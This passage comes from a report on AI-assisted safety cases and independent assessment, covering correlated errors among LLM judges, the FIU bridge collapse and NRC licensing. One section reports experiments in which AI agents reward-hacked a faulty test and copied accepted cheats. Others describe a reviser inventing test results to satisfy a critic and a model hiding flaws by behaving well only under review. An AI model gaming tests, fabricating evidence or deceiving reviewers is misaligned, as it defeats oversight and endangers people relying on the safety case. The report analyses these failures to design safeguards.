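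*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a larger panel on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did no better than its best member. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

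Some of those 51 items may not be ordinary mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so the models may share a different but reasonable reading. People's errors also overlapped in this experiment, though less than the models' did. It is therefore fairer to compare a panel of AI critics with a panel of human reviewers, who also share blind spots, than with an ideal panel whose errors are independent.

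None of these experiments measured how often models miss the same flaw in a safety case. The models chose between given answers, whereas a critic has to notice that something is missing, so the percentages won't carry over exactly. But safety cases surely contain flaws that are hard to find too, and by the mathematics above, that is enough to make separate critics miss the same ones.

### When the critic resembles the author

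A company that drafts with one model will be tempted to use the same model as its critic. Earlier research found that models overrate their own output, and Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model solves the problem. They had nine models judge answers to thousands of difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a much smaller Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct. Graded against an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

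Much of this apparent favouritism may be shared error. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge that gets a question wrong will mark another model right for giving the same wrong answer. Hiding the author's name from the critic won't prevent this, but providing evidence might, because a critic that can open the alarm's test reports doesn't have to rely on its existing assumptions.

The problem is worse when the same model writes and criticises the draft. The flaws left in the draft are ones the model failed to avoid while writing, so an unusually high share of them are hard for it to detect as a critic.

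### Voting and debate

Three critics will produce a long list of objections, many of them wrong. A simple way to shorten it is to keep only the objections that at least two critics raise. This is how the three arrangements compare on the draft with 100 flaws:

| Arrangement | Ordinary flaws found, out of 90 | Hard flaws found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 85.5 | 1.0 |
| Three critics, majority vote | 89.3 | 0.3 |
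| Three critics, merged findings | 90.0 | 2.7 |

Voting among several critics finds more flaws overall than a single critic does, but it makes hard-to-spot flaws even less likely to be found. If only one of three critics flags that every alarm test ran at mealtime speed, the vote discards the objection. It is reasonable to use votes to decide which objections the engineers read first, as long as they see all of them.

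More sophisticated voting is unlikely to fix this. Kohli tried established methods, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. Even when given the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

The advantage of debate over voting is that a critic in the minority can show the others its evidence. It could quote the page of the test report that gives the pump's speed, and a sensible judge would then accept the objection even if every other model had missed it. But a debate about whether the alarm is loud enough won't reveal that it sounds too late if neither side thinks of that. A judge may also favour the side that argues better. In all four studies of shared error above, the models answered separately, so the results don't show whether debate would beat a vote.

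Debate is therefore more useful for settling an objection than for finding one. Critics should first list their objections separately. If they disagree about one, two models can debate it while consulting the sources, and an engineer can read the exchange and decide.

### What loops do well

A critique loop is cheap enough to run every night, and it checks the last page as carefully as the first. A human reviewer who has read 11 versions will probably skim the twelfth. In the example, a single pass finds 95% of the 90 ordinary flaws, such as wrong units, claims with no evidence, and sections that contradict each other. A second critic leaves only about 0.2 flaws. If an engineer changes the alarm delay from two hours to one and forgets to update three other sections, the loop can find all three by morning.

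Engineers can then spend their own time on harder questions, but they need to know that the flaws left in the draft are mostly ones the AI is bad at noticing. After two critics have reviewed it, 8.1 of the 8.3 remaining flaws are hard ones. The easy flaws that usually warn a reader to be careful are almost all gone.

The reviser creates another risk because its job is to produce a draft that the critic accepts, and it can sometimes do this without fixing the flaw. Suppose the critic objects that nobody tested the alarm at low flow. The reviser should mark the claim as unsupported and ask for a test, but it could instead falsely write, "Testing confirmed that the alarm sounds in time at all delivery rates," and the critic might be satisfied.

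### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

This behaviour can spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code required a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code that recognised particular test inputs. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it as faulty, while a cheating agent could write code that returned the required wrong answer.

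Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

Agents copied earlier cheats even when an AI reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, the reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agent could still see the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and so had a method that worked on the faulty test. 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway.

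Vaid also found that the wording of the instructions matters. When agents working alone were told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this. A company that tells its reviser "the draft is finished when the critic has no objections" gives it a very similar instruction.

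Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, and 82% if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Handing the next problem to a new agent also helped. After an agent had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, the cheating rate on the next was 70% if the agent continued in the same conversation, but 39% if a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. When the first agent had never seen a cheat, the rate was 32% in both cases.

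Safety cases differ from programming problems with a faulty test. The experimenters planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That doesn't show that any one supplier's models are safe, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, agents that revise a draft while reading each other's accepted text have the same basic structure as these teams. If they accept a section with an invented test result, other sections may end up with invented results too.

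### A critique procedure for the pump

A company can reduce these problems by giving each critic a blind first pass. The critic works in a new session and sees no other critic's objections, no earlier review and no label marking the text as accepted. The company combines the findings only after every critic has finished.

The critics should also have different sources and tasks. Rewording the prompt isn't enough. Hossain and colleagues used two styles of prompt, and on their main dataset, judges with different styles made the same errors just as often as judges with the same style. All of those judges had the same information, though, and the railway students differed in what they did rather than in how someone had phrased their instructions. For the pump, the tasks could look like this:

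| Critic | What it receives | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | The draft and all test reports | State what each test measured, and flag every claim that goes further |
| Model B, from another supplier | The design files, but not the draft | List how the pump could fail to deliver insulin, for comparison with the draft |
| Model C | Complaints and repair records | Find events that the draft treats as impossible or leaves out |
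| Simulation | The pump's software | Block the tube at every permitted delivery rate and time the alarm |
| Diabetes nurse | The top claim and a pump | Describe what goes wrong at home |

The last two are included because the most useful tool to pair with a language model may not be another language model. A simulation would show a 15-hour delay at 0.1 units per hour even if nobody suspected a problem.

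Next, the company needs to know what its critics miss. It can test them all together by planting flaws in a draft, just as it can test a human checker or a single model. Someone outside the drafting team should choose the flaws. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar test for judges, using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the errors they share.

The planted flaws have to be as hard as real ones. If the company plants only ordinary flaws, two critics in the example will find 99.75% of them, and the company will conclude that they miss almost nothing when they actually miss 8.3%. Good candidates are flaws that earlier AI reviews overlooked and people found later, such as after a complaint. They also need sorting by type, because an average would hide the variation that does the damage. By the rule of three, critics have to find all 30 of 30 planted flaws of one type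 before the company can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of that type. With invented results, the outcome might be:

| Type of planted flaw | Found by at least one critic | What the company does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or unit | 30 of 30 | Relies mainly on the critics and checks a sample |
| Test that doesn't support the claim | 24 of 30 | Has an engineer compare every safety-critical claim with its test as well |
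| Assumption that nobody wrote down | 7 of 30 | Gives the search to people and treats silence from the critics as no evidence |

Planting flaws also measures shared error directly, without assuming anything about whether the models err independently. It can't practically show that the models catch nearly every flaw, because showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted flaws of each type. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

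The company should then avoid adjusting every critic until each one finds all the planted flaws. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If the company keeps some planted flaws secret and replaces them regularly, it can tell whether the critics have improved in general or only on the examples used to adjust them.

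A log of rejected objections keeps those that only one critic raised from being lost. It could use the defeater cards that Gohar and colleagues propose. The reviser should never be able to reject an objection, because it could then finish its task just by rejecting objections. An engineer decides which objections to reject, and someone else rereads every rejected objection about a hazard that could kill, along with a sample of the rest. That second person should also check the objections that the merging step removed as duplicates. People can read the log freely, but the critics shouldn't see it before their first pass, because in Vaid's experiments even rejected cheats spread.

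Finally, the company needs a rule for when to stop. "No critic has any objections" is a poor one, because critics with the same blind spot will reach that point quickly, and a reviser can learn to bring it about. A better rule would let the loop stop when all of these are true:

- Every critic has completed its task on the current version, in a new session.
- The critics have met a target, set in advance, for each type of planted flaw that the company relies on them to find.
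- People have finished their own search for the types that the critics are bad at finding.
- A named engineer has closed every serious objection with evidence, a change to the pump or a written acceptance of the risk.

If the budget runs out first, the safety case is unfinished, even if the last three rounds produced no new objections.

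## Arranging independent assessment

After the pump company has criticised its own safety case, someone outside the team should assess it, because the company chose its critics, set their tasks and can overrule their objections. An independent assessor has to be free of that control, and two widely used standards specify how much independence is required.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012 is a standard for checking software and systems, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The 2004 edition, IEEE (2005), grades assessors on three kinds of independence. Technically independent assessors use their own staff and form their own opinion of the system. Managerially independent assessors don't answer to the developer, who therefore can't steer what they examine. Financially independent assessors have a budget that the developer doesn't control. The standard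 describes five arrangements:

| Form | Who assesses | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the project's lead company | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
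| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who mainly check that the team follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The looser forms have advantages. Integrated assessors give the developers faster feedback, and internal ones already know the system. But internal assessors may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error, colleagues may press them to be lenient, and managers may spend the assessment budget on fixing development problems. IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition, IEEE 1012-2024.

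IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, ties independence to risk. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that a plant rarely needs, SIL 1 allows up to one failure in 10 demands, and SIL 4 allows fewer than one in 10,000. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's table of minimum independence, which amounts to this:

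| Level | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department in harder cases |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

A company's own assessors can qualify as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from the development team's, according to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*. A small company may have to hire outsiders even when the assessor only needs to be an independent person. Intertek (2026), which sells assessments, offers to act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

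### What NASA's assessors do

NASA runs its own independent verification and validation programme for software-intensive missions. The work spans the first concept documents to operations, according to NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023). Fitz (2017) names three principles that guide it: criticality, the "Three Questions" and an assurance strategy (a plan for the analysis).

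Criticality means assessors rank the system's capabilities by risk and concentrate on the riskiest. They then ask whether the software does what it should, whether it avoids doing what it shouldn't, and how it behaves when something goes wrong. For the insulin pump, the second question would cover a 20-unit dose for a six-year-old, and the third a wearer who pauses the pump while its tube is blocked.

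The ranking is also a weak point because it depends on someone judging the risks correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS two levels below "catastrophic", so assessors who trusted that rating would have spent less time on that hazard.

Project managers may want less assessment than the rules require. The National Academies, which advise the US government, warned in a review of Space Shuttle software that deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent verification and validation (IV&V). Managers are most tempted to do this when a large change arrives late, which is also when a project most needs the checks. At NASA, the chief of safety and mission assurance reviews proposals to tailor the IV&V requirement, so a project manager doesn't make the final decision.

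The evidence on what IV&V catches is thin. NASA's software handbook reports that assessors found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well after both had entered operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on them. It credits new methods, tools and perspectives for these discoveries. Some of the problems IV&V finds could endanger a crew. But the handbook is an agency's general description of its own programme, and it doesn't show how many serious faults the assessors missed, or whether the developers would have found the same faults as the assessors if given the same money.

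The number of faults found wouldn't show how good the assessment was. As IEEE points out, a low count can mean that the developers did good work, that the assessors did poor work, or both. If an assessor reports three faults in the pump's safety case, that could be because the document is excellent or because the assessor barely read it.

### The Florida bridge and its independent reviewer

Florida International University (FIU), in Miami, wanted a footbridge over an eight-lane road. FIGG Bridge Engineers designed it and a contractor, MCM, built it. On 15 March 2018, with only the main span in place, the bridge fell onto traffic waiting at a red light. One worker and five people in vehicles died. The NTSB traced the collapse to errors in FIGG's calculations, which an independent reviewer had failed to catch.

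The bridge was a concrete truss, with a single row of posts and diagonals between the deck and a canopy. Near the north end, a sloping diagonal called member 11 came down to the deck and pushed outwards along it. Steel bars crossing the joint, together with friction from the weight pressing down on it, had to hold the diagonal in place. With the values that FIGG used, the design formula comes to

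capacity = 0.9 × (60 × A + P)

where A is the area of the steel bars in square inches and P is the force clamping the joint together. The 60 is the strength of the steel in kips per square inch (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), and the 0.9 is a safety margin.

FIGG overestimated P. Designers multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 when checking whether it could break something. In this joint the weight also helped, by adding friction, so a cautious designer would have multiplied it by 0.90 when calculating P. FIGG used 1.25 and included the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be on the bridge. It overestimated the joint's capacity by about 20%.

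FIGG also underestimated the push on the joint, designing it for less than 1,000 kips although its own model of the completed bridge gave about 2,000. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG disregarded the higher figure. Four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration later modelled the bridge as it stood on the day of the collapse, each with different software, and got between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. FIGG had provided 4.8 square inches of steel, and the investigators roughly estimated that the joint needed another 13.

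The designer's side disputes this explanation. Equipment World's *NTSB* quotes a statement that the engineering firm WJE tested full-scale replicas of the joint and found the fundamental cause to be a failure to roughen the concrete under member 11. The NTSB agreed that the surface was too smooth, but concluded that the joint would have been too weak even if roughened. It also found that FIGG's drawings had no instruction to roughen these joints. Under either explanation, a reviewer had to examine the joint to find the problem.

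### Why the review missed the joint

The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) required a review of unusual bridges "using different programs and independent processes" from the designer's. FIGG, the designer, had planned to have another of its own offices do the review. In June 2016 FDOT told FIGG that it needed a separate firm, which FIGG had not budgeted for.

The engineering firm Louis Berger offered to do the review for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Within a day or so, Louis Berger agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks.

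Louis Berger did use a different program and built its own model of the bridge, but it modelled only the finished structure and checked the forces within the posts and diagonals, not the joints between them. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for this "was not agreed upon with the designer." The NTSB found no sign that anyone had changed the contract to reflect this. Louis Berger still certified that the plans met all the requirements, which included checking the bridge at each stage of construction.

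The stages mattered because each one loaded the bridge differently. The main span would eventually connect to a second span, but when it collapsed it was resting alone on two piers. But FIGG's model of the finished bridge had also shown a very large force at the joint, so if Louis Berger had checked the joints, it could probably have found the error without modelling the stages.

Louis Berger also lacked the state's qualification for complex concrete bridges, which requires three engineers with at least five years' experience each. FDOT had turned down its application in 2013, but a processing error put the firm on FDOT's online list of qualified firms. Louis Berger sent FIGG a printout of that list, and neither FIGG nor FDOT checked further.

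### Nineteen days of cracks

The bridge gave a warning that no reviewer could have had from the plans:

- On 24 February, workers removed the temporary supports and heard a loud crack. They found a crack where member 11 met the deck.
- On 28 February, the inspection firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, reported cracks and asked whether the designer had expected them.
- On 10 March, crews set the span on its piers and released the tension in the steel rods inside member 11. The cracks grew much worse.
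- On the morning of 15 March, FIGG presented a repair plan to everyone involved and repeated that the cracks were not a safety concern. Workers tightened the rods again, and the bridge fell.

Engineers often accept cracks of up to 0.4 millimetres in reinforced concrete. Some of these were more than 40 times as wide.

Tightening the rods pressed the joint together, which is probably why it seemed sensible, but member 11 sloped at only 32 degrees, so each unit of extra clamping force added 1.6 units of outward push. FIGG's engineer thought the repair needed no new review because it only returned the bridge to an earlier condition. When Bolton, Perez and Associates asked at the meeting for a review of the remedial work, it learned that workers were already preparing to tighten the rods, and nobody closed the road.

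| Party | Role | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|---|
| FIGG | Designer | Its calculation errors were the probable cause; it misjudged the cracks and got no independent review of the repair |
| Louis Berger | Reviewer | Its inadequate review contributed to the collapse |
| MCM | Builder | It did not stop work or act to close the road |
| Bolton, Perez | Inspector | It could have closed the road together with FDOT and FIU, but did not |
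| FIU | Owner | It did not stop work or act to close the road, and had no licensed engineers on its staff |
| FDOT | State overseer | It did not act to close the road, and should have checked the reviewer's qualifications |

In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that each organisation seemed to assume the bridge must be safe if the designer's engineer said so. He called Louis Berger's explanation about money "both disingenuous and unconscionable". The NTSB recommended requiring reviewers of such bridges to check the forces at every joint. Florida's manual had required a "comprehensive, thorough" review but had not mentioned joints.

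### Independent on paper

Louis Berger was a separate firm with its own staff and software, although the designer chose it and negotiated its fee. Its review failed because it didn't examine the joint. An assessor who uses AI could examine everything and still fail by repeating the author's errors.

Suppose the pump company's directors hire a separate firm, pay it from a budget the drafting team doesn't control, and have it report only to them. By the usual tests, the firm is independent in all three ways. The firm then asks a language model what is missing from the hazard analysis. If the same model drafted the analysis, it has already missed blockages at low flow once and may well miss them again.

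Switching models might not help. If the firm reuses the company's prompt, which describes the wearer as an adult, a different model may also leave out children. If the firm searches the company's document index, which contains last year's alarm requirement but no complaints, any model will use an outdated requirement and have no information about the late alarms.

IEEE warns that assessors may share a developer's assumptions and tools, but it raises this mainly about assessors on the developer's own staff. Elsewhere, the 2004 edition suggests writing a separate prototype to compare with existing software, and says that two independent sources should rarely make similar errors. But Knight and Leveson had found in 1986 that separately written programs often shared errors.

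A further condition could deal with this. Before reading the author's argument, the assessor should have:

1. Separate models. The assessor uses a different underlying model from the author's, or none.
2. Separate sources. The assessor gets test reports, complaints and design files from the people who produced them, and decides which to request.
3. A separate first analysis. The assessor writes and dates its own list of hazards and doubts.

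### Testing the condition on past failures

None of the failures covered so far involved language models, so "models" in the table means any analytical tools. The answers are judgements made with hindsight.

| Failure | Separate tools | Separate sources | Separate first analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida bridge | The reviewer had them, and they didn't help | Little help; the weak joint was in the plans | Yes, but only if it covered the joints |
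| Ariane 5 | Little help | Yes, if the assessor obtained the new rocket's flight path | Yes, with the flight path |
| 737 MAX reaction time | Little help | Yes, if the assessor timed airline pilots | Perhaps; the four-second figure came from official guidance |
| Nimrod | Little help | Yes, if the assessor asked the ground crew | Yes; the independent adviser signed without reading the reports |

Using separate tools would have helped least, since none of these failures began with a faulty tool. Separate tools should matter more when a language model writes the hazard analysis, because some of the judgement then comes from the tool. But strong models from different suppliers still make many of the same mistakes, so changing only the model, which is the easiest step for an assessor, probably helps the least.

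The Florida bridge also shows that the condition is not enough. Louis Berger had its own program and its own model of the bridge, but left out the part that failed. So an assessor also has to list what it did not analyse. Had Louis Berger written "We did not check the joints or the construction stages," FDOT would have had a reason to reject the review.

The strongest objection is that the condition may force an assessor to use a worse model. If the author already uses the best one available, a weaker model will miss faults that the best one would have caught. The assessor can avoid most of this loss by using any model it likes after it has dated its own analysis. The assessor also needs to know which model the author used, so the author's provenance record should name the underlying model. A product's name may not reveal it. Idaho's drafting tool, for example, was a Microsoft product that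 ran on an OpenAI model.

A separate first analysis also costs more because it duplicates work. A company could require one only for hazards that could kill someone, just as IEC 61508 reserves the most independent assessors for the most critical functions.

A company can also test the condition directly, using an old safety case in which people later discovered flaws. It selects the flaws that the author's model misses, then gives the case to two similarly skilled assessors, one who uses the author's model and document index and one who meets the condition. If the first finds 2 of 20 flaws and the second finds 9, the separation was worthwhile.

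For the pump, the directors could write these terms into the assessor's contract:

- The directors choose and pay the assessor, and confirm its qualifications with whoever issued them.
- Both sides agree the scope before the fee. If the fee falls, the assessor names what it will leave out, and the directors accept or refuse the gap in writing.
- The scope covers every permitted delivery rate and every state of the pump, including filling, pausing and restarting. These are the pump's equivalent of construction stages.
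- The assessor states which models, prompts and sources it used, and what it didn't examine.
- Any repair goes back to the assessor before anyone uses it on a pump that a person is wearing, even if the engineers think it only restores the original design.

### Regulators that use AI

A regulator is usually the last outside reader of a safety argument. Graham reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening licensing reviews. The NRC is trying out an in-house generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot to find precedents and compare documents.

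The agency has also reduced its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15%. It presents this as part of a broader effort that includes drafting safety evaluations earlier, so the 15% doesn't measure what AI contributes. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes an AI-assisted process and projects that it would cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. Neither figure shows whether reviewers would find as many faults.

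The agency has good reason to hurry, because a presidential order gives it 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors (Axios, *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025). Its stated aim is for AI to help staff "efficiently make risk-informed decisions" (Flanders and Sall, *NRC's AI Journey*, 2025). People still make the decisions, but a reviewer who reads a model's summary first can anchor on it, just as a hazard analyst does.

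Most of what Britain's ONR has published on AI concerns systems inside a plant. In May 2026 it reported on a seven-month project with industry about AI that interprets images, for example during inspections. It concluded that existing regulation suits such systems, though the findings are not a formal regulatory position. The project also considered how AI fits into nuclear safety cases, but as something a case has to justify, not as a tool for writing one.

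Two reports that ONR commissioned from Adelard briefly discuss documents. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists writing safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk of AI in plant control systems in two ways, which give opposite answers when applied to a drafting tool. The first is based on autonomy and rates a tool that only informs or advises as low risk. The second is based on consequences and rates AI as high risk if its failures affect critical safety functions and are hard to detect, for instance because the output is "plausible but wrong". The second rating fits an AI-written safety case much better, because an error in the text could persuade people to run a reactor too hot even though the tool doesn't control the plant.

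### When applicant and regulator use the same model

This could happen soon. Atomic Canyon has trained a model on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, and its chief executive told Axios that both the NRC and the industry would need AI to meet the new deadlines. Microsoft already supplies a drafting tool to Idaho's laboratory and Copilot to the NRC, although the two tools may not run on the same model. The NRC also took part in the trial that produced the 208-page licence application, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Nuclear News reports that the Energy Department wants to set up a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing.

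Working together lets the NRC's staff learn how the drafting tools fail and lets applicants fix missing sections and broken references before they submit anything. The danger is that both sides' models may make the same errors. If the regulator's model confuses safety limits with operating ranges, as the tool in that trial did, it will not flag a draft that makes the same mistake.

An applicant that can run the regulator's model could make this worse without meaning to. It will naturally revise the application until the model produces no more questions. The regulator's own run will then find almost nothing, however many faults remain, because the applicant has already removed everything the model can detect.

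Regulators can keep shared tools for clerical checks, such as whether every required section is present, and use the following measures for safety questions:

- Ask applicants which models they used, and start the review with a different one.
- Keep some prompts and test cases secret, and change them regularly.
- Pick some safety-critical sections at random for specialists to analyse from the original data, before they see any AI output.

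The random selection is the most useful, because an applicant can't prepare for it by running a model. It also lets the regulator measure what its AI misses, which it would need to do before claiming that faster reviews are as good as the old ones.

### When a model assesses itself

The overlap would be greatest if an AI developer asked a model to review its own safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. It criticises AI developers' safety cases for treating a model as safe because its developer found no problems when releasing it. A jet engine maker, by contrast, also has to justify its decisions throughout the design.

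When a safety argument rests on having found no problems, its strength depends on who looked for them. A model reviewing its own safety case could catch wrong numbers and missing citations, but it may not recognise a weakness in its own reasoning. If it had learned to behave well only during tests, it could also behave well during the review and leave the problem hidden. Its approval should therefore count as almost no evidence that it is safe. An outside assessor would need to choose its own tests, run them without the model's help, and see the training records as well as the developer's summary of them.

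## Signing the document and keeping the record

After the independent assessor reports, the pump company's chief engineer must sign the safety case or refuse. Suppose the company has fitted the more sensitive sensor, and the safety case now claims that a complete blockage sets off an alarm within two hours at every rate the software permits. The AI critics have no objections left, and the assessor is satisfied. The chief engineer could still sign without having done the calculation, as Daniel Duncan did when he approved the Hyatt's second rod.

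### What the signatory should be able to do

Before signing, the chief engineer should be able to do the following without the AI's help:

1. Explain each main claim. The pump's lowest rate is 0.1 units per hour and the sensor trips after at most 0.2 units of trapped insulin, so the alarm takes at most two hours.
2. Reproduce the key results or confirm them independently. The division takes a minute. A technician can also block a pump at the lowest rate and time the alarm. For a large simulation, an engineer outside the drafting team could rerun it or check the answer roughly by hand.
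3. Name the strongest remaining doubt. Here it is that the claim has no margin. A sensor that trips at 0.21 units sounds the alarm six minutes late.
4. Show that the review took long enough. If the safety case has 40 main claims and 10 key results, half an hour for each claim and two hours for each result comes to 40 hours.

As with the hazard search, the company should set the review time before drafting starts. fissionstack notes that the Energy Department, in its announcement about the 208-page licence document, said a "reviewing agent" will check AI-generated documents against NRC guidance. Such an agent can reduce the number of mistakes the chief engineer has to deal with, but its running time doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

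Logged hours are weak evidence, since a file can sit open while its reader does something else. The assessor would do better to pick three claims at random and question the chief engineer about them. Duncan could say that two rods were basically the same as one, but he would have struggled to say what load the fourth-floor joint carried.

No single person could pass this test for a whole reactor. Specialists can each pass it for their own part and sign that part, and the chief engineer has to explain how the parts fit together. Someone also has to be responsible for the connections between the parts, which nobody was at the Hyatt.

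### Grounds for refusing

The chief engineer should refuse to sign if any of these is true:

- Nobody at the company can explain a claim whose failure could kill someone.
- A safety-critical number has no source except the model's draft.
- A serious objection is still open, or someone has closed it without evidence.
- The draft has changed since the engineers checked it.
- Managers have cut the review below the time they agreed to.

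A refusal to sign should be in writing and state what is missing and what would fix it. If a manager then looks for someone more willing, that person will find the refusal in the record. American nuclear licensing rules include a section on employee protection, 10 CFR 50.7, listed in the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*.

The chief engineer can also sign a narrower claim. At 0.2 units per hour, the alarm takes at most one hour, which leaves plenty of margin. The company could sell the pump with 0.2 as its lowest rate until it has a better sensor, as long as the software blocks lower rates.

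### A record for one claim

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks engineers to keep records of all data inputs, processing methods, AI tool assessments and validation procedures. The records have to support the engineer's claim to have had responsible charge. PEGNL also wants the version and source of each tool and a note of what the AI did. Suppliers rarely disclose their training data, so for language models PEGNL instead accepts evidence that the supplier is reputable and has documented the tool's limitations, that the tool suits the task, and that any documents it retrieves are of good quality.

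Neither list includes the criticisms that engineers rejected, although an investigator would probably want to read those early. This invented record for the alarm claim includes them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Safety case version 7, section 4.2: at every rate the software permits, a complete blockage sets off an alarm within two hours |
| Model | Model A, version 4.1, 3 March; settings on file |
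| Prompt | "Argue this claim from the attached sources only"; full text and full output on file |
| Sources | Sensor test report, revision C, page 12; software settings list, revision F, page 3 |
| First draft | "Testing confirmed that the alarm sounds within two hours at all delivery rates." |
| Edit | J. Okafor, hazard analyst: "False. We tested sensors, not every rate. Rewrote the claim as a calculation from the trip volume." |
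| Criticism accepted | Model B: all 30 sensors came from one batch. The company tested 30 more from a second batch |
| Criticism rejected | Model C: the alarm may be late at high altitude. L. Brandt, sensor engineer: the sensor measures pressure relative to the outside air (test report, page 20). S. Iyer, clinical lead, reread this and agreed |
| Checks | L. Brandt: the slowest of 60 sensors tripped at 0.19 units, so 0.19 / 0.1 = 1.9 hours. A technician, P. Novak, blocked one pump at the lowest rate and timed the alarm at 1 hour 48 minutes |
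| Strongest remaining doubt | Even with 60 good sensors, up to 5% of all sensors could trip later than 0.2 units |
| Signature | M. Castellanos, chief engineer, 28 March, version 7; 41 hours of review |

The 5% comes from the rule of three (3 / 60). The chief engineer might reasonably refuse to sign while that doubt remains, or ask the factory to test every sensor before shipping it.

The record includes the model's output as well as its prompt because the same prompt may produce different text next time, and the supplier may have retired the model by the time anyone asks. The first draft and the edit are also worth keeping because they show that the model invented a test and that a named person noticed, so a later reader knows to look for the same fault elsewhere.

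Software can fill in much of this automatically. *From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear) describes an Idaho National Laboratory system and its trial on a safety report for a small university research reactor, with about 140 source documents. The system labels each passage with its document, page, section and import time, plus a code that changes if anyone alters the text. These labels stay attached through to the draft. The system also marks old revisions as superseded, which would help with the pump's outdated alarm requirement. Where the sources don't cover a required topic, it prompts the model to insert a visible marker.

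People still need to take part in the checks because the system can miss a sentence that contradicts its source. It flags a sentence if it isn't similar enough to any source passage, but "the alarm sounded within two hours" is very similar to "the alarm did not sound within two hours". An optional second model can judge the flagged sentences. Mandelli and colleagues suggest giving the regulator that model's log to show that the draft had an independent review, but the review isn't very independent if both models are copies of the same one.

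### Three questions for the assessor

Siddique points out that two FMEA tables can look identical when engineers reasoned through one and used AI only to format it, while an AI proposed the failures in the other and engineers accepted them without a search of their own. The paper gives assessors three questions for telling such tables apart:

1. Which arrangement of people and AI produced each part of the analysis?
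2. If the AI drafted first, is there evidence that it finds enough of the hazards?
3. Where did the safety claims come from?

The engineers can answer the first question with their dated hazard list. The second is harder to answer because Siddique's threshold depends on guessed values. Results from a trial on an earlier pump would be a good answer, but an assessor should be suspicious if the engineers offer only the formula.

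For the third, the assessor can count how many failure modes came from the AI. If 110 of 120 did and engineers changed only the wording, Siddique argues that the analysis can be no better than the AI's ability allows. This is a good warning about the whole list but a poor guide to individual rows, because a failure that an AI proposed and an engineer reproduced on a bench has better support than one that an engineer wrote from memory.

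### "Complete and accurate in all material respects"

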